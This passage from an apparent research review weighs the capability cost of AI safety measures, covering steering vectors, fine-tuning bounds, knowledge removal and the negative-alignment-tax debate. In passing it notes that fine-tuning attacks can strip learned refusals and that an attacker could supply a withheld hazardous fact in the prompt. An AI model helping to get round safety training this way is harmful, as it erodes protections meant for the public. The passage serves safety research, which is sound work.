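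The theory also doesn't account for resistance to relearning. It measures how far a hidden state has moved towards safety, and an attacker who could make an equal shift in the opposite direction would undo the gain. Young adds that safety against adversarial inputs probably reduces capability more than the average case the theory describes. So even if the theory is right about ordinary safety training, it doesn't predict how much capability a model would lose from a lasting change.

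### Why steering damages general ability

*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) studies a case where the loss of helpfulness is quadratic instead of linear. Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's hidden states while it runs, without changing its weights. The researchers find the vector by comparing hidden states on contrasting texts, such as harmful and harmless instructions, and multiply it by a coefficient $r$.

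They measure alignment $A$ as the probability of a good answer minus the probability of a bad one, so it runs from −1 to 1. Helpfulness $P$ is the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. With the constants combined, their two results are

$$A(r)\ge\tanh\!\big(kr+\operatorname{artanh}A_0\big),\qquad P(r)\le\frac{P_0}{P_0+(1-P_0)\,a\,(1+br^2)}$$

where $A_0$ and $P_0$ are the values without steering. Near $r=0$, the bound on alignment rises in proportion to $r$, while the bound on helpfulness falls in proportion to $r^2$. Halving the vector roughly halves the alignment gain but cuts the loss to a quarter.

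The loss is quadratic because Wolf and colleagues assume that steering adds random noise to unrelated answers. In an invented example, a correct answer has a weight of 6 and two wrong answers have weights of 1 each, so the model is right 75 percent of the time. Steering multiplies one wrong answer's weight by $e^r$ and the other's by $e^{-r}$. The first gains slightly more than the second loses, and the difference grows with the square of $r$. If alignment starts at −0.5 and $k=1$, the results are:

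| Coefficient $r$ | Alignment | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 75.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 72.7 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 44.4 |

Going from 0 to 0.5 improves alignment about as much as going from 1 to 2, but the larger step loses more than nine times as many correct answers.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B and measured helpfulness on MMLU subjects such as international law and on the coding test HumanEval. The curves had roughly the predicted shapes. A coefficient of 2.5 was enough to reverse the sign of the alignment score, and the researchers consider the resulting loss of helpfulness tolerable. However, they chose the constants to fit the curves, and separate estimates of those constants were often several times smaller. The experiments therefore support the shape of the trade-off better than the explanation for it.

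The loss in this theory is general, but it has little to do with safety itself. The bound on helpfulness depends on $r^2$, so it is the same whichever way the vector points. The researchers also steered the chat model towards racist answers, and its helpfulness fell in the same way.

Wolf and colleagues point out that training, unlike steering, doesn't necessarily create random noise in other abilities. A steering vector shifts the hidden states on every prompt, including questions about international law. Training can make the shift depend on the prompt, as Mou and colleagues' low-rank updates did. It can also include a retain loss that corrects side effects as they appear.

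If the loss from steering grew in proportion to the vector's size, the noise explanation would be wrong, because proportional growth would suggest a systematic overlap like the one in Young's theory. To extend the result to deep safety training, researchers would need to show that large trained changes also cause a loss that grows with the square of their size. Steering isn't durable, since anyone who runs the model can leave the vector out, so it can't provide that evidence.

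### Conflicting answers to the same prompt

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) mainly concerns the reverse problem, although its title suggests a direct answer. A developer fine-tunes a safe model to improve some skill, and the question is how much of the new skill the developer has to give up to keep the model safe.

In the first of their two settings, the developer mixes safety data into the fine-tuning and gives it a weight $\lambda$. The shortfall $G_f$ in the new skill, compared with the best possible performance, then satisfies

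$$G_f\le\lambda\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{both}}\hat D(x)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big)$$

The sum covers only prompts that occur in both the safety data and the skill data. $\hat D(x)$ is how common prompt $x$ is in the safety data, and the KL divergence measures how much the desired answers differ. If a tenth of the safety prompts also occur in the skill data, the desired answers to those prompts differ by 2 nats, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the shortfall is at most 0.1 nats. If the datasets share no prompts, the shortfall is zero.

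This result is encouraging because it implies that safety and skill conflict only when the same prompt calls for two different answers. Maths problems and requests for weapons instructions hardly overlap, so a model should be able to handle each as well as if it had trained on that one alone.

But the proof compares the trained model with one that gives the ideal skilled answer to every skill prompt and the ideal safe answer to everything else. It assumes that the network can represent such a model, which is the main point in dispute, because knowledge inside a network may be too entangled to allow it.

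The experiments also used a general instruction dataset in place of safety data. Chen and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on Orca, which contains answers from GPT-4, and treated that as its safety training. They then fine-tuned the model on code, reasoning problems or other general instructions while penalising any loss on Orca. The shortfall was smallest for code, whose prompts look least like Orca's. This shows that dissimilar tasks interfere less, but the experiments don't test whether a model can keep refusing harmful requests.

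In the second setting, the developer uses no safety data and instead keeps the weights close to those of the safe model. This preserved what the model had learned from Orca but limited its learning of the new skill more than mixing in data did.

Later experiments with real safety tests gave mixed results. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares ordinary low-rank fine-tuning with SafeLoRA, a version designed to preserve safety. SafeLoRA made both fine-tuned Llama models safer but consistently less capable. The Qwen models didn't follow this pattern, and SafeLoRA markedly lowered both safety and accuracy in one of them, an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on science questions. A method that lowers both doesn't achieve the best available trade-off, so a capability loss under SafeLoRA doesn't show that the loss is necessary.

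Chen and colleagues' bound predicts that a model will fail to make some gains, mainly in skills adjacent to the safety data. If models trained jointly on harmful requests and maths, with no overlap between the two, kept losing maths ability however long they trained, that would be strong evidence against the theory. The halved reasoning scores that Huang and colleagues reported aren't such evidence, because their safety training included no maths.

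### Facts with two uses

According to the entanglement argument, dangerous knowledge shares too much with useful knowledge for any method to remove one and keep the other. A different training method could separate two subjects that share parts of a network by accident, but no method can separate subjects that require the same facts. If designing a vaccine and designing a weapon both depend on knowing how a virus evades the immune system, a model that doesn't know this can't do either.

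Anthropic accepts a version of this argument in its post on removable modules, acknowledging that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. But its experiments are the best evidence so far against the claim that entanglement causes general loss. Switching off a virology module left performance on general text almost unchanged, so most of what these models know evidently doesn't depend on virology.

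These experiments provide much less evidence about losses in adjacent subjects. When Shilov and colleagues confined biology to removable weights, the model lost much more in medicine, chemistry and environmental subjects than in general knowledge. Some of that loss may come from imperfect separation, but some probably comes from facts that biology shares with those subjects.

The loss of adjacent knowledge might still be small if a developer could choose which facts to remove. Suppose a weapon requires three pieces of knowledge. Nurses use the first every day, vaccine researchers use the second, and almost nobody has a legitimate use for the third. Removing only the third would stop the model from giving complete instructions and do little harm to legitimate users. But an attacker could find the one missing piece elsewhere and put it in the prompt, or a capable model might work it out from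 the other two.

A model could also keep all three pieces and learn when to withhold them. Refusal training does this, so the model loses no knowledge, but anyone who removes the refusals can still get at it. Entanglement is therefore a problem for deep safety training in particular, because the more a method relies on the model not knowing something, the more harmless uses of the same facts the model loses.

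A single model could refute the claim that this loss of adjacent knowledge is unavoidable. It would have to score at chance on hazardous virology, stay there after a serious fine-tuning attack, and match an unrestricted model on clinical and undergraduate virology. The filtering experiments came closest, but O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their measure of harmless biology. Even such a model wouldn't show that every hazardous subject can be separated from related harmless knowledge. Attacking and defending computer systems, for example, may have more in common than developing biological weapons and developing vaccines do.

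### Why some cost is inevitable

There is a simple logical argument that safety can't be entirely free. Let $C(\theta)$ be the capability of a model with weights $\theta$. The safe models are a subset of all possible models, so the best safe model can't be more capable than the best model overall:

$$\max_{\theta\,\in\,\text{safe}}C(\theta)\;\le\;\max_{\theta}C(\theta)$$

No experiment could refute this inequality, but it proves very little. Its two sides may be equal, and if they aren't, it doesn't show how large the gap is. It also compares the best possible models, and real models are far from that, so safety training could make a real model more capable without contradicting the inequality.

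A more practical version of the argument concerns decisions about how to develop and use a model. Almost every safety measure can be adjusted to give more safety and less capability, or the reverse. Testing a model before release uses staff and computing power that could have gone into the next model. Requiring a person to approve each action makes a system slower and rules out plans that no person can understand. A system without internet access or money can do less harm, but also less work. A system that interprets laws and customs cautiously will pass up some actions that would have been fine. If such trade-offs are unavoidable, it makes no sense to reject a safety proposal just because it involves one, and it is more useful to ask how much capability the proposal gives up.

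These examples are convincing, but most of them don't change what the model can do. Jan Leike separates three taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022): worse performance than an unaligned model, the money and effort spent on alignment, and the delay before release. Testing causes the second and third. Human approval and limited internet access make the whole system less effective, but the model itself would get the same score on MMLU. So the practical argument can be right even if deep safety training causes no intended, adjacent or general loss of capability. To refute it, someone would have to show that developers who cared only about performance would choose the same testing and oversight.

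*Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) replies that some lost capabilities have no market value. For example, a system that plans billions of years ahead may be dangerous, but nobody today would pay more for it than for one that plans over a much shorter period. This argument concerns capabilities that developers remove on purpose, and it works only for those without a legitimate market. It would fail for a dangerous ability that customers want, such as finding security flaws in software.

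In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) makes the most extreme claim, that training for capability generally pushes against safety. In Young's terms, the angle would usually be more than 90 degrees, so moving a model straight towards safety would usually lower its general capability. Some models have become much safer and kept their scores without any special protection, which is evidence against such a general claim.

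### Whether safety can make a model more capable

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that some safety methods make models more capable, so developers would want to use them anyway. Its main example is RLHF, which researchers developed partly for alignment and all the leading companies adopted because people found the resulting models far more useful. The post also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper reporting that alignment training improved large models but lowered the capabilities of those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

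Another example in the post is rewarding a model for each step of its reasoning instead of only for the final answer. According to the post, this made OpenAI's o1 models both better at hard problems and more resistant to jailbreaks. This is weak evidence, because much else about those models was also new.

The post suggests that a good method can shift the whole curve, so that a developer gets more of both safety and capability but still has to choose between them at the margin. In the example with a 120-degree angle, this would be like increasing the budget from 1 to 2. The model could then become safer and more capable than before, but the last part of the safety gain would still reduce capability.

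A commenter on the post raised a serious objection. RLHF usually rewards both helpful and harmless answers, and the gain in usefulness may come entirely from rewarding helpfulness. A model trained only for helpfulness might have been even more capable, and compared with it, the model also trained for harmlessness would still have a positive tax. The authors replied that some techniques inherently improve both safety and capability, and that RLHF is the best example. But Meta varied the amount of safety data while keeping the helpfulness data fixed, which showed that the two kinds of reward can be separated, so RLHF seems a poor example.

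Another commenter argued that the comparison should account for money. If a company spends a million dollars on a safety method that slightly improves a model, but ordinary training would have improved it twice as much for the same money, the method has a cost even though the scores went up. This is correct accounting, but by that standard almost every method has a cost, because almost nothing is the best possible use of a training budget.

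RLHF also doesn't show that deep safety training can raise capability, because a few updates can remove the refusals RLHF teaches. Filtering gives somewhat better evidence, since Shilov and colleagues' filtered models gained general knowledge and the removal of biology knowledge was fairly durable. But the models also lost some knowledge of neighbouring subjects, so part of the gain was a shift from one kind of capability to another.

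A controlled comparison could test the negative-tax argument, which is about general loss. Researchers would train two models with the same method, computation and data, except that one would get safety examples where the other got equally varied and well-written examples on harmless subjects. If the safety-trained model never performed better across a range of methods and model sizes, extra training would explain the reported gains better than the safety content would. To apply to deep safety training, the comparison would also need to include a fine-tuning attack on the safety-trained model.
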